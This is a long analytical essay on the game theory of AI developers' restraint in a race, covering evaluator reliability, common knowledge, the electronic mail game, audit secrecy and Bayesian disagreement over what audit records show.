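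However good B's evaluator is, it doesn't help if A doubts its reliability. If B realises that A has these doubts, B should expect A to race, and so should race too. B's choice therefore depends on A's opinion of B's evaluator, A's choice depends on what A thinks B believes about that opinion, and so on. Common knowledge that the evaluators are effective would end this regress.

Common knowledge is the simplest way to specify these beliefs, but it may not be the only one. We could instead let each developer hold a private estimate of q, provided we also specify what the others believe about that estimate. Heath's objection therefore leaves open whether restraint is possible without common knowledge. It does show that an evaluator can satisfy p/q > 1 + 1/r while both developers race, because the developers act on their estimates rather than on the true rates in the inequality.

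Heath prefers to explain cooperation by repeated dealings between self-interested people. They cooperate as long as everyone else does, and after the first breach everyone stops. With the running payoffs, a cheat gets 1 instead of 2/3 today, a gain of 1/3, and then loses 1/3 in every later round. Cheating leaves the cheat worse off overall if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before. Such cooperation requires no special disposition, but others have to notice the breach, and in a prisoner's dilemma it breaks down if everyone knows which round is last. Frontier developers release new models every few months, which favours Heath's approach, but it would fail if a developer expected the next model to give it a permanent lead.

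### The cost of detection

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988), which Mintoff cites in defence of translucency, that emotions such as guilt can work as signals of honesty because they show involuntarily and are hard to fake for people who do not feel them. Companies have no facial expressions to observe. The nearest equivalents are the delays and hard-to-stage records discussed earlier, which take resources to produce or examine, whereas an observer can notice a blush with almost no effort.

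In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) examine what happens when detection costs money. One player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to repay the trust. Each player is equally likely to have either role. Some players pay a fixed cost to learn the other's type with certainty, while the rest learn nothing about it. More successful kinds of player become more common over time.

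In the running example, both players get 1/3 without trust and 2/3 if trust is repaid, while betrayal gives the victim 0 and the betrayer 1. Under the conditions that Güth and colleagues derive, detection can be worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff of the player who checks by less than 1/12. If it lowers that payoff by 1/24, it is worthwhile when between 25% and 75% of players are trustworthy. Below that range there are too few trustworthy partners to find, and above it players do better by trusting everyone and accepting an occasional loss. Once players who do not check normally trust everyone, trustworthiness spreads only if more than half of all players check.

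When most players are trustworthy, players stop checking and cheats become more common, until checking is worth its cost again and the cycle repeats. With these numbers, the population circles around a point where 75% are trustworthy and half of the players check, without settling there. In the running example, 80% of developers are restrained, so at a cost of 1/24 nobody would have a reason to keep paying for audits, even though the audits help keep that share high.

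I don't expect AI developers to follow this cycle exactly. Güth and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which players decide strategically whether to buy information, as developers do. One audit can also serve many readers, which lowers the cost to each. Güth and colleagues also assume that the share of trustworthy players is common knowledge, so their model doesn't cover cases where developers disagree about how many of their rivals are restrained.

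### Acting on private beliefs

Capraro and Halpern (2018) need much less common knowledge in *Translucent Players*. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit, b. A player who intends to cooperate believes the other will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that, if they switched to cheating, the other would notice with probability α and cheat in return.

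Cooperating then promises βb − c. Cheating saves the cost, but the other player now cooperates only if they were going to and fail to notice the switch, so it promises (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

The payoffs in the running example fit this form if we measure them relative to joint racing. Holding back lowers a developer's own payoff by 1/3 and raises its rival's by 2/3, so the condition becomes αβ ≥ 1/2. A developer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back should do so too if it thinks the rival would notice a switch to racing at least 62.5% of the time. The rival also has to notice early enough to respond, so an audit that exposes the switch a year later would not count towards α unless the developer cared about later rounds.

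Both α and β are the player's own beliefs and part of the player's type. Capraro and Halpern say their results do not depend on where the beliefs come from or what the other player actually does. They avoid Heath's demand only because they ask when one player would find cooperation rational. Suppose A and B both put β at 0.8, but A puts α at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.5. A holds back because 0.56 is above one half, and B races because 0.40 is below it. A gets 0, although both acted rationally on their beliefs. An audit regime meant to produce joint restraint therefore also needs the players' beliefs to be compatible.

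Capraro and Halpern offer the theory to explain why people in experiments cooperate even with anonymous strangers. The condition correctly predicts that they cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is. People may bring to the laboratory an everyday expectation that others will detect their intentions. This is some evidence that people act on beliefs about being noticed. A company's board may not carry over such habits, because it has lawyers and analysts to tell it when nobody is watching.

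### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Everything so far assumes that a developer would gain most by racing while its rival holds back, but critics object that winning a race to build a dangerous system may be worse than no race at all. Suppose racing alone ends in a disaster with probability x, and the disaster would be four times as bad for the developer as winning would be good. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if 4x > 1 − x, or x > 20%. So a developer that puts the risk at 10% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 30% prefers joint restraint to any other outcome.

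Game theorists call the second situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who wants the highest average payoff should hunt stag only if the other is more than 75% likely to do so.

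To see what this changes for developers, swap the two highest payoffs in the running example. Joint restraint is now worth 1 and racing against a restrained rival 2/3, while joint racing and being exploited remain at 1/3 and 0. A restrained developer averages 1/3 + 2rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3, and one that always races averages 1/3 + rq/3. Restraint pays when

p/q > 1/(2r).

With r = 0.8, the threshold falls from 2.25 to 0.625. Even an evaluator that passed everyone would meet it, because its ratio is 1. The evaluator's ability to sort developers into types matters much less, because exploiting a partner is now worth less than cooperating with it.

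With the new payoffs, a developer still does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose A sees a stag hunt but thinks there is a 40% chance that B considers the danger small and will race regardless. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B sees the same game, in which case A expects B to trust it enough to hold back 80% of the time. A therefore puts the chance that B holds back at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and races. B may in fact agree with A about the danger and race for the same reason. Heath's objection still applies, but the developers now have to judge each other's estimates of the danger as well as each other's dispositions.

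Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave out this disagreement. They model two countries that have the same information and see the advantages and risks in the same way. Each country chooses between normal development and a faster approach with less attention to risk, and exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence, which could replace human thinking in most important tasks. Both countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". But because their model assumes that countries agree about the risks, it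 does not explain how they could come to agree.

Whether it makes sense to pause first also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees its rival pause does best to race, just as Hume's second farmer withholds his help. In a stag hunt, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the second player has every reason to follow. The US Treasury official said that America could not pause because China would not. That reason matters only in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma America would do better to race even if China did pause.

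If A could pause first and B could verify it, B would no longer have to trust A. The only remaining risk for A would be that B considers the danger small, so the chance that B follows would rise from 0.48 to 0.60. Pausing would give A an average of 0.60, compared with 1/3 if both raced.

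## What it takes for an evaluator's reliability to be common knowledge

Frontier developers can seldom see for themselves whether a rival has paused. More often, a developer would learn from an evaluator that a rival had paused, and would then have to judge whether the rival trusts that evaluator too. Heath's condition was that the effectiveness of detection be common knowledge. Taken literally, this means that every developer knows detection is effective, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Nobody could check these requirements one by one, but an audit regime may still be able to satisfy them all at once, or to work with less than common knowledge.

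### The definition, level by level

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical version in 1976. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, K¹(E) means everyone in a group knows E, K²(E) means everyone knows K¹(E), and Kᵐ(E) means everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(E). E is common knowledge if Kᵐ(E) is true for every m.

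Let E be the sentence "this evaluator misses one racing developer in four" (q = 0.25 in the running example). A and B are restrained developers who would both rely on an evaluator with that miss rate, but not on one that misses 60% of racing developers.

| Level | What it requires | What can happen if knowledge first fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B each know the rate | A thinks it is 60%, and races |
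| 2 | Each knows that the other knows it | A suspects that B thinks it is 60%, expects B to race, and races |
| 3 | Each knows that the other knows that they know it | A suspects that B thinks A believes 60%, expects B to race in anticipation, and races |

Few people can follow such reasoning past the fourth or fifth level. Lewis solved this by deriving the whole hierarchy from one public event. Suppose the evaluator announces its rate at a meeting that all developers attend. The rate becomes common knowledge if four conditions hold: every developer knows that the announcement took place; anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else does; each can infer the rate from the announcement; and each knows that the others draw the same conclusions from it. The levels then follow as logical implications, so nobody has to think through them.

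A well-attended meeting satisfies the first two conditions. The other two require the developers to believe the evaluator and to know that the others believe it. If even one developer dismisses the evaluator's claims as self-serving, its reliability is not common knowledge.

In Aumann's version, a fact is common knowledge only if no chain of possibilities, however long, leads from the actual situation to one where the fact is false. Each step leads to a situation that one of the parties can't rule out in the situation before it. Suppose the evaluator mails its error study separately to A and B, and both read it. A can't rule out that B left the envelope unopened, and if B had, B couldn't rule out an error rate of 60%. This chain ends in a situation where the rate is 60%, so the actual rate is not common knowledge, although both developers know it.

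Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what he had defined need not be knowledge or even true. Agreement about an evaluator's miss rate helps only if the agreed figure is roughly right. Suppose all developers publicly accept a miss rate of 25% when the true rate is 50%. None of them doubts that the others trust the evaluator, so the restrained ones hold back as planned, and they average 0.51 while racing developers average 0.60.

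### The electronic mail game

Without a public event, developers might try to get close to common knowledge by exchanging many private assurances. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that people with even a very large number of levels of knowledge about what each other knows can act quite differently from people who have common knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of two friends trying to meet for dinner, but the same numbers can apply to two developers, A and B. The evaluator has a 51% chance of being unreliable, in which case both should race, and a 49% chance of being reliable, in which case both should hold back. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both make the right choice. A developer that holds back alone gets −4, and every other outcome is worth 0. So when the evaluator is reliable, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is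 more than two-thirds likely to do so.

Only A learns whether the evaluator is reliable. If it is, A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, say 1%, of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

If B receives nothing, B concludes that the evaluator is almost certainly unreliable and races. Suppose A has sent the first message and hears nothing back. Either the message failed (probability 1%), or it arrived and B's confirmation failed (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The chance that B received nothing is therefore 1 / 1.99 = 50.25%. B would race in that case, so the chance that B holds back is at most 49.75%. That is less than two-thirds, so A races, despite knowing that the evaluator is reliable.

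If B received the first message but no answer to its confirmation, then by the same arithmetic it is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation never reached A. A would then race, so B does too. The same step applies to exchanges of any length. After seventeen messages, both developers know that the evaluator is reliable, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels. They still race, as they would have without any messages. The running example requires a chance of only one half, but 49.75% falls short of that too.

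### Near-certainty at every level

In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a less demanding condition than common knowledge. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extended it to more general kinds of information. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. This p is a degree of confidence, unrelated to the p in the running example, so it is clearer to use a number, as in common 0.9-belief. Common 1-belief is essentially common knowledge. When the number is close enough to 1, people behave much as they would with common knowledge.

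Small doubts add up over many levels only if each level brings a new one. With a new 10% doubt at each of six levels, confidence falls to about 0.53 (0.9 to the sixth power). *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough.

Suppose the mediator is an independent body that knows whether the evaluator is reliable. If the evaluator is reliable, the mediator tells A and B separately, and each message again has a 1% chance of failing. A developer that receives its message is 99% sure that the other received one too, so whenever both messages arrive, both developers are 99% sure that both arrived. Monderer and Samet's theorem implies that this is enough to make the evaluator's reliability common 0.99-belief. Since 99% is more than two-thirds,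 each developer can hold back when it receives its message, provided it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, this works as long as fewer than a third of messages fail. A's doubts at every level concern the same message to B, whereas in Rubinstein's game each further level depends on another message that might have failed.

Common p-belief can still fail if developers form their own estimates. Suppose A and B each estimate the evaluator's miss rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand, and their estimates differ by at most two percentage points. Both would rely on the evaluator at any rate up to 36%, the limit in the running example. To be 90% sure that B's estimate is under 36%, A needs an estimate of 34.4% or less. To be 90% sure that B's is under 34.4%, A needs 32.8% or less. Each further level lowers the figure by another 1.6 points. If A's estimate is 25%, A passes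 six levels and fails the seventh, even though both developers are certain that both estimates are acceptable.

Kajii and Morris show that such a collapse happens at any level of confidence above one half, however small the private differences are. It does not happen when there are no differences. This is a strong argument for publishing one figure that everyone reads, even if each developer could make an equally good estimate on its own.

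### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose that all developers privately accept the running example's figures, p = 0.8 and q = 0.25, but each doubts that the others do. A restrained developer that distrusts the evaluator won't hold back on the strength of a certificate, so count it as racing. If a share t of restrained developers trust the evaluator, the effective restrained share falls from 0.8 to 0.8t. Gauthier's inequality then requires

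3.2 > 1 + 1/(0.8t), which gives t > 0.57.

Restraint therefore pays only if a developer expects more than about 57% of restrained developers to trust the evaluator.

| Restrained developers expected to trust the evaluator | Effective restrained share | Average from restraint | Average from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
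| 25% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.37 |

If every developer expects only half of the others to trust the evaluator, they all race, even though all of them trust it.

The 57% is probably too low. It treats a distrustful developer as though the evaluator would pass it only 25% of the time, like other racing developers. But such a company is sincerely restrained and has the records to prove it, so it would pass about 90% of the time. Trusting rivals would see its certificate and hold back, and it would race. Allowing for this, and multiplying all payoffs by 3 as before, restraint pays if

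0.64t − 0.72(1 − t) − 0.05 > 0.40t.

The terms on the left are the gain from trusting partners, the loss to distrustful ones and the loss to racing developers. The term on the right is what a racing developer would gain. The threshold rises to about 80%. An auditor could lower the threshold again by asking each company whose certificates it would act on and stating the answer on the certificate.

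Developers' expectations about each other's expectations matter too. A may expect 90% of restrained developers to trust the evaluator, which is above both thresholds. But if A thinks those developers expect only half of their rivals to trust it, A should predict that they will race. The developers need something like common 0.9-belief that they trust the evaluator, which is much weaker than common knowledge but more than a survey of private opinions would provide.

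### Which audit practices create public events

Publishing an error rate meets Lewis's first two conditions if everyone reads the publication and knows that the others do. The rate must first be measured, for example in an open proficiency test. Testers give the evaluator cases whose answers they already know, such as company records with planted falsifications, and count its mistakes in front of an audience.

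Suppose the evaluator misses 10 of 40 planted cases. That score can become common knowledge among everyone who watches, but the underlying miss rate does not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 41%, which includes rates above the 36% limit, where restraint would not be worthwhile. If the evaluator missed 100 of 400 cases, the interval would shrink to roughly 21% to 30%, entirely below the limit. Nobody could stage 400 mock audits of whole companies, but testers might be able to prepare 400 falsified documents.

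A joint announcement can tell developers each other's positions, which publication alone does not. If all frontier developers declare together that they accept the 25% figure and will act on the certificates, each learns that the others have committed to this and knows that they have learned it too. Racing developers can also sign, so the announcement is weak evidence about dispositions. It is better evidence that the restrained signatories trust the evaluator, because a restrained company that did not trust it would have little reason to sign.

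The effect of announcing an evaluator's error rate depends partly on who announces it. *Social Norms, Higher-Order Beliefs and the Emperor's New Clothes* (Wahhaj, 2012) interprets Hans Christian Andersen's story, in which swindlers claim that their cloth is invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for office. In this reading, a minister who sees no cloth keeps quiet if he thinks the others believe in it, or if he thinks that nobody believes in it but that everyone supposes the others do. A child's remark ends the pretence because a child cannot be unfit for office. An evaluator that announces its own error rate has an obvious interest in a low one, so the announcement would work better coming from a body with no stake in the result.

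The story also illustrates a danger for audits. Developers might keep honouring certificates from an evaluator that none of them trusts, because each thinks the others do. One credible public criticism could then end everyone's restraint at once, even if it contained no new information about the evaluator.

Confidential reports create only private knowledge. An evaluator may show a client a thorough analysis of the evaluator's own mistakes, but the client's rivals don't see it, and the client can't assume they have seen anything similar. Every reader of a redacted report can see that something is missing, but can't tell who has read the full version or whether the missing pages would have been reassuring.

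Bilateral contracts, in which two developers show each other their findings, can fail even if there are enough of them to inform everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the economist Michael Chwe that shows why. Suppose each of four developers is willing to slow down if at least three of the four do, and each knows only whether the developers it has contracts with are willing. A and C each have contracts with B and D, but not with each other. A knows that three developers are willing, including itself, but it doesn't know whether C is. If C were unwilling, B would need D to slow down, and B doesn't know whether D is willing, so B wouldn't risk slowing down. A therefore can't rely on B. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody slows down.

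Now suppose A, B and C all have contracts with one another, and D has one only with C. There are still four contracts, but A, B and C have common knowledge of their willingness, and they slow down. They also have to know who has contracts with whom, so the contracts can't be secret. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on Rubinstein's game, finds a similar problem when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A single meeting of all the developers can therefore achieve more than a long series of smaller ones.

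### Why evaluators keep their tests secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why evaluators resist publishing their tests, which would be the simplest way to let everyone judge an evaluator. A developer that obtains the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer measures how the model handles new problems. Publishing only the scoring method encourages developers to optimize their models for the score. Tests on subjects such as cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information.

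Test questions are hard to keep secret even during the test. Evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through the developer's interface, so the developer may be able to record the questions. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld the fully private set.

Developers also have secrets, including model weights, training methods and sometimes the exact version under test. Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator needs to know that the developer will not swap in a different model after the test, but the developer may not want to identify its versions precisely. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing methods mostly protect the developer and neglect the evaluator, which makes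 it harder to trust the evaluator's independence and results. They use "common knowledge" for whatever both sides know, which is only mutual knowledge on Lewis's definition. Their usage also leaves out the developer's rivals, who are deciding whether to slow down.

Because of this secrecy, a rival can't see whether the tests were rigorous or trivial, so it has to take q on trust. Publishing the tests would remove that doubt but could raise q by showing developers how to pass. Suppose the share of racing developers that pass rose from 25% to 40%. With p still at 0.8, the ratio p/q would fall from 3.2 to 2. Restraint requires a ratio of 2.25, so nobody should rely on the evaluator, even though everyone would know exactly how it worked.

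An evaluator could reveal less by publishing its score on a proficiency test while keeping its own questions secret, or by publishing old tests once it has stopped using them. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware-based methods that might protect both sides. These methods could help keep q low, but rivals who don't understand the cryptography would still have to trust somebody who does.

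### Can developers coordinate without common knowledge?

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks common knowledge is much less important for explaining social behaviour than philosophers and economists have supposed. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) discusses two generals who will win if they attack together and suffer a catastrophic defeat if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger who may not get through. In standard models they never attack, however many messages arrive, because they never reach common belief that they will attack. Lederman finds it absurd that they should still refuse after seventeen messages. In experiments on very similar problems, many people do the equivalent of attacking after a limited number of messages.

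Lederman traces the result to the models' hidden assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Here, a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman proves that if the generals share this belief in rationality only up to some finite level, however high, both can be rational and attack without common belief that both will attack.

His doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, gives a simpler explanation of how people coordinate. A general needs only to believe that the other will attack. If an angel separately told each general that the other would attack, each could reasonably attack without knowing anything about the other's beliefs. Ordinary people learn from experience that others usually act after a few messages, so they act too.

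The thesis also argues that people often lack common knowledge of things in plain view. Two game-show contestants win a million dollars each if both press a button and a tree in front of them is taller than six inches. The tree is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so they obviously should press. But each can judge its height only to within six inches, and the other's best guess only to within one inch. One contestant knows that the tree is at least 5 feet 4, but knows only that the other knows it is at least 5 feet 3. The minimum height drops by another inch with each further level of knowledge about what the other knows. After about sixty levels, they no longer have mutual knowledge that the tree is taller than six inches.

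This argument is weaker for a published error rate than for the height of a tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Immerman has replied that the chain breaks if people know that some intermediate values are impossible. Readers of a printed "25%" do not wonder whether it looked like 24.9% to somebody else. The argument is stronger for judgements such as "this evaluator seems thorough", which vary slightly from reader to reader, as estimates of height do.

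Lederman is right that Heath's condition is stronger than restraint requires. In the running example, A holds back if it expects enough restrained rivals to do the same, whatever its reason for expecting this. If A thinks 90% of them honour certificates as a matter of routine, without considering anyone else's opinion, A need not consider further levels either.

But frontier developers have had little chance to form such a routine. Lederman's explanation relies on long experience of successful coordination, and these companies have hardly ever slowed down based on one another's certificates. *Uncommon Knowledge* adds that in daily life people usually gain more from coordinating than they lose when it fails. Someone who waits for a friend who never comes loses fifteen minutes. A developer that fears giving its rival a permanent lead is closer to Rubinstein's players, who lose more by acting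 alone than they gain by acting together.

The experiments that Lederman cites also give some support to public announcements. People coordinate more often when they share public information than when they exchange unreliable messages, though by less than the theory predicts. He attributes the difference to people's greater familiarity with public announcements, which would be a reason to use them even if they never produce common knowledge.

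Developers could gain experience with one another's certificates by first relying on them for precautions such as a two-week delay, where a rival's cheating would do little damage. Each success would give them more reason to expect another, at least while the stakes stay low.

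## Why the same audit record can leave parties disagreeing about the evaluator

Developers may continue to disagree about an evaluator's reliability even as its audit record grows. Economists have a well-developed argument that rational people should end up agreeing, but it depends on premises that audits of AI developers often fail to meet. An audit regime may therefore be unable to rely on starting with small precautions and waiting for developers to agree.

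### The case for expecting agreement

The argument starts by assuming that two developers, A and B, have a common prior, meaning that they would give every statement the same probability whenever they had the same information. Any difference between their estimates of an evaluator must then come from something only one of them has seen. Most game theory makes this assumption, including the standard treatment of Heath's game tree.

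In the 1976 paper that gave his definition of common knowledge, Aumann also showed that if two people have a common prior, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. This holds however different their private evidence is.

To prove this, suppose A and B have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that A puts the chance that an evaluator is strict at x and B puts it at y. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Whatever A might have seen privately, consistent with M, must lead A to the estimate x, or x would not be common knowledge. The chance that the evaluator is strict given M alone is the average of A's estimates over all those possibilities, so it is also x. The same reasoning for B gives y. Because A and B have a common prior, they must assign the same probability given M, so x = y.

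Parties can learn each other's evidence from their stated opinions alone. Suppose a strict evaluator's findings survive an independent check 80% of the time and a lax one's 40% of the time. A and B both start with even odds that the evaluator is strict, and each privately checks one finding. A's survives, which doubles the odds of strictness and raises A's probability to 0.67. B's fails, which cuts the odds to a third (0.20 / 0.60) and lowers B's probability to 0.25. When they announce these probabilities, each can infer the other's result. Both then apply the two results to the original even odds and arrive at 0.40.

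Suppose A had started at 0.67 and B at 0.33, and each knew the other's starting point. The same exchange would leave A at 0.57 and B at 0.25, so they would still disagree after pooling all their evidence.

Accumulating evidence is supposed to remove such differences. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that a person who uses Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth if the signals are informative and the person did not rule out the truth at the start. Two people who see the same signals should therefore end up agreeing even if they began far apart. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the related theorem that two people's predictions of future signals will merge if they agree about which events are impossible.

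When both parties know an evaluator's pass rates, audit results can quickly settle a disagreement about how many developers are restrained. Suppose A and B both know that an evaluator passes 90% of restrained developers and 20% of racing ones, but A thinks 80% of developers are restrained and B thinks 50% are. A expects 76% of audits to end in a pass, and B expects 55%. If 76 of the first 100 audits are passes, that result is about 13,000 times as likely under A's view as under B's. Even if B had initially given A's view only a 1% chance, B would now be more than 99% sure of it.

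### Does anyone have a common prior?

In 1995 the economist Stephen Morris reviewed the usual arguments for assuming a common prior and found none strong enough to exclude models in which people start with different priors. Rationality, as economists normally define it, requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't determine the starting probabilities.

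According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Faruk Gul questioned in 1998 whether a common prior makes sense when there is no "ex ante stage", a time before anyone had private information. Card players have such a stage, because before the deal they all face the same deck. Two AI companies were never equally ignorant of an evaluator, because their boards, lawyers and engineers brought different experience. A model can still include an imaginary first stage, but then it is hard to say why the companies' actual beliefs should derive from it.

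Aumann had defended the common-prior assumption by arguing that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He replied to Gul, also in 1998, that the assumption doesn't require an actual earlier stage, because it can be stated as a restriction on what people believe now. Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg made that restriction precise. In finite models, people's beliefs are compatible with a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to win.

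The two readers in the earlier certificate example, who gave a certified company a 0.82 and a 0.60 chance of being restrained, fail this test. If the first reader pays the second 0.71 for a ticket that pays 1 if the company is restrained and nothing otherwise, each expects to gain 0.11. If both still want the bet after explaining their figures to each other, they have no common prior.

Aumann's reply answers Gul's objection about what a common prior means, but it does not answer Morris's point, because a restriction on present beliefs can be clear and still be false of the people in question. For audits, the common prior would therefore have to come from experience, and the argument has to rest mostly on the merging of opinions.

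### One pass rate and two explanations

In the example where B came round after 100 audits, both developers knew how often the evaluator passed each type. That is the fact in dispute when they disagree about the evaluator. Suppose instead that they know only the outcomes, and that the evaluator passes 70% of the companies it audits. A and B explain this differently:

| | A's view | B's view |
|---|---|---|
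| Developers that are restrained | 80% | 50% |
| Restrained developers that pass | 80% | 90% |
| Racing developers that pass | 30% | 50% |
| All developers that pass | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that a certified developer is restrained | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Chance that a failed developer is restrained | 0.53 | 0.17 |

On A's view, 64 of every 100 companies are restrained and pass, and 6 are racing and pass. On B's, the figures are 45 and 25. With the threshold of 0.75 from the earlier example, A would act on a certificate and B would not. (Neither view quite satisfies Gauthier's inequality. A's gives p/q = 2.13 where 2.25 is needed, and B's gives 1.62 where 3 is needed. The dispute here is therefore only over whether a developer that is already restrained should rely on a certificate.)

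More certificates can't settle which view is right. Both views imply a 70% pass rate, so any sequence of passes and failures is equally likely under either, and Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose A gives its own view a 90% chance and B's 10%, while B does the reverse. A then puts the chance that a certified developer is restrained at 0.89, and B puts it at 0.67. Both estimates stay the same after ten thousand audits with seven thousand passes. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds, because A and B predict the same pass rate for next year even though they disagree about what a pass shows about the developer.

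Many explanations fit a 70% pass rate. The evaluator might be perfect and 70% of developers restrained, or it might pass 70% of developers at random, in which case a certificate is no evidence of restraint. The pass rate alone can't settle which explanation is right, because it depends on three unknown percentages: the share of developers that are restrained, the share of restrained developers that pass, and the share of unrestrained developers that pass.

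Auditing every company twice would not help distinguish A's view from B's if the evaluator's mistakes are independent, because 53% of companies would pass both audits on either view. A third audit would separate the views only slightly, with 34.5% of companies passing exactly two of the three audits on A's view and 30.9% on B's. Telling those figures apart reliably would take several hundred companies, and there are only a few frontier developers. An evaluator that one company has fooled will probably make the same mistake again, in which case its repeated verdicts provide even less information.

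If A and B publish their estimates, their disagreement can become common knowledge. A then knows that B will ignore A's certificate and race, so A races too. Making the evaluator's full record public has not given them the shared confidence they need to hold back.

### How little doubt is enough

The developers in the 70% example were very unsure about the evaluator's pass rates. Acemoglu and colleagues show that even if the developers had been almost sure of those rates, they could still have disagreed substantially.

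Suppose A and B want to know whether an evaluator is strict or lax, and can observe how often its audits report a serious problem. A is nearly certain that a strict evaluator would report a serious problem in 80% of audits and a lax one in 20%. B is nearly certain that the figures are 82% and 18%. Each allows a margin of half a percentage point either way, and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is uninformative. A starts out 67% sure that the evaluator is strict, while B starts out 33% sure.

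Over a very long run, 80% of the audits report a serious problem. A becomes virtually certain that the evaluator is strict. B had expected a rate of 82% or 18%, and chance can't explain a two-point gap in such a long record. B therefore concludes that the rate is uninformative and stays at 33%. The same evidence has doubled the difference between their probabilities, from about 33 points to 67. If the rate had been 82%, B would have become certain and A would have stayed at 67%. Before any audits take place, each expects to learn the truth and expects that the other won't.

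Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this fragility is general. In any model where two people know exactly how often each signal occurs in each situation, adding a suitable, vanishingly small doubt about those frequencies is enough to make both almost sure that their beliefs will end up far apart. This can happen even if they agree about which frequencies are most likely.

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, shows that people will eventually agree if each is completely certain of the signal's frequency, even if their figures differ. If B were certain of its figures, it would have to conclude that the evaluator is strict, with a true rate of 82%, and that the observed 80% was an improbable chance result. Acemoglu and colleagues find this certainty unappealing because B would never question its model, however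 badly it fitted the evidence.

It is also enough if both are certain about the direction of the evidence, so that they always treat a serious finding as at least slight evidence that the evaluator is strict. The 2016 paper shows how this condition can fail, using the example of inspectors who suspect a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites seems conclusive, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. Similarly, a reader might be reassured when every leading developer passes its first audit but suspicious if none has failed after ten years, and two readers may disagree about when reassurance should give way to suspicion.

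When some doubt remains about direction, the outcome depends on how people react to surprises. Suppose A expects a strict evaluator to report problems in 60% of audits and a lax one in 40%, while B still expects about 80% and 20%. The rate turns out to be 60%, as A expects from a strict evaluator, but this surprises B. If B's doubts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of five points, a 60% rate is more than 20 billion times likelier from a strict evaluator than from a lax one, and B becomes convinced that the evaluator is strict despite the surprise. If B's doubts follow a thick-tailed curve, where probability falls only with the square of the distance from the expected rate, 60% is just four times likelier from a strict evaluator. B's probability that the evaluator is strict then rises from 33% to 67% and stops there. Narrowing the thick-tailed curve doesn't help, because the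 ratio stays close to four.

Small doubts are generally harmless if their distribution has thin tails, as the normal and exponential do, but can be harmful if it has thick tails, as the Pareto does. Nobody knows which kind of distribution describes a board's doubts about an auditor. Thick tails seem more plausible for a new profession, where a surprising result might easily mean that the whole method is unsound.

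Vanishingly small doubts probably matter little for AI audits, however, because their effect takes so long to appear. In the first example, B would need more than ten thousand audits before the gap between 80% and 82% outweighed B's confidence in its own figures. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs come very close together for a long time before they separate. The practical danger comes from large doubts like those in the 70% example, which prevent agreement from the first audit onwards.

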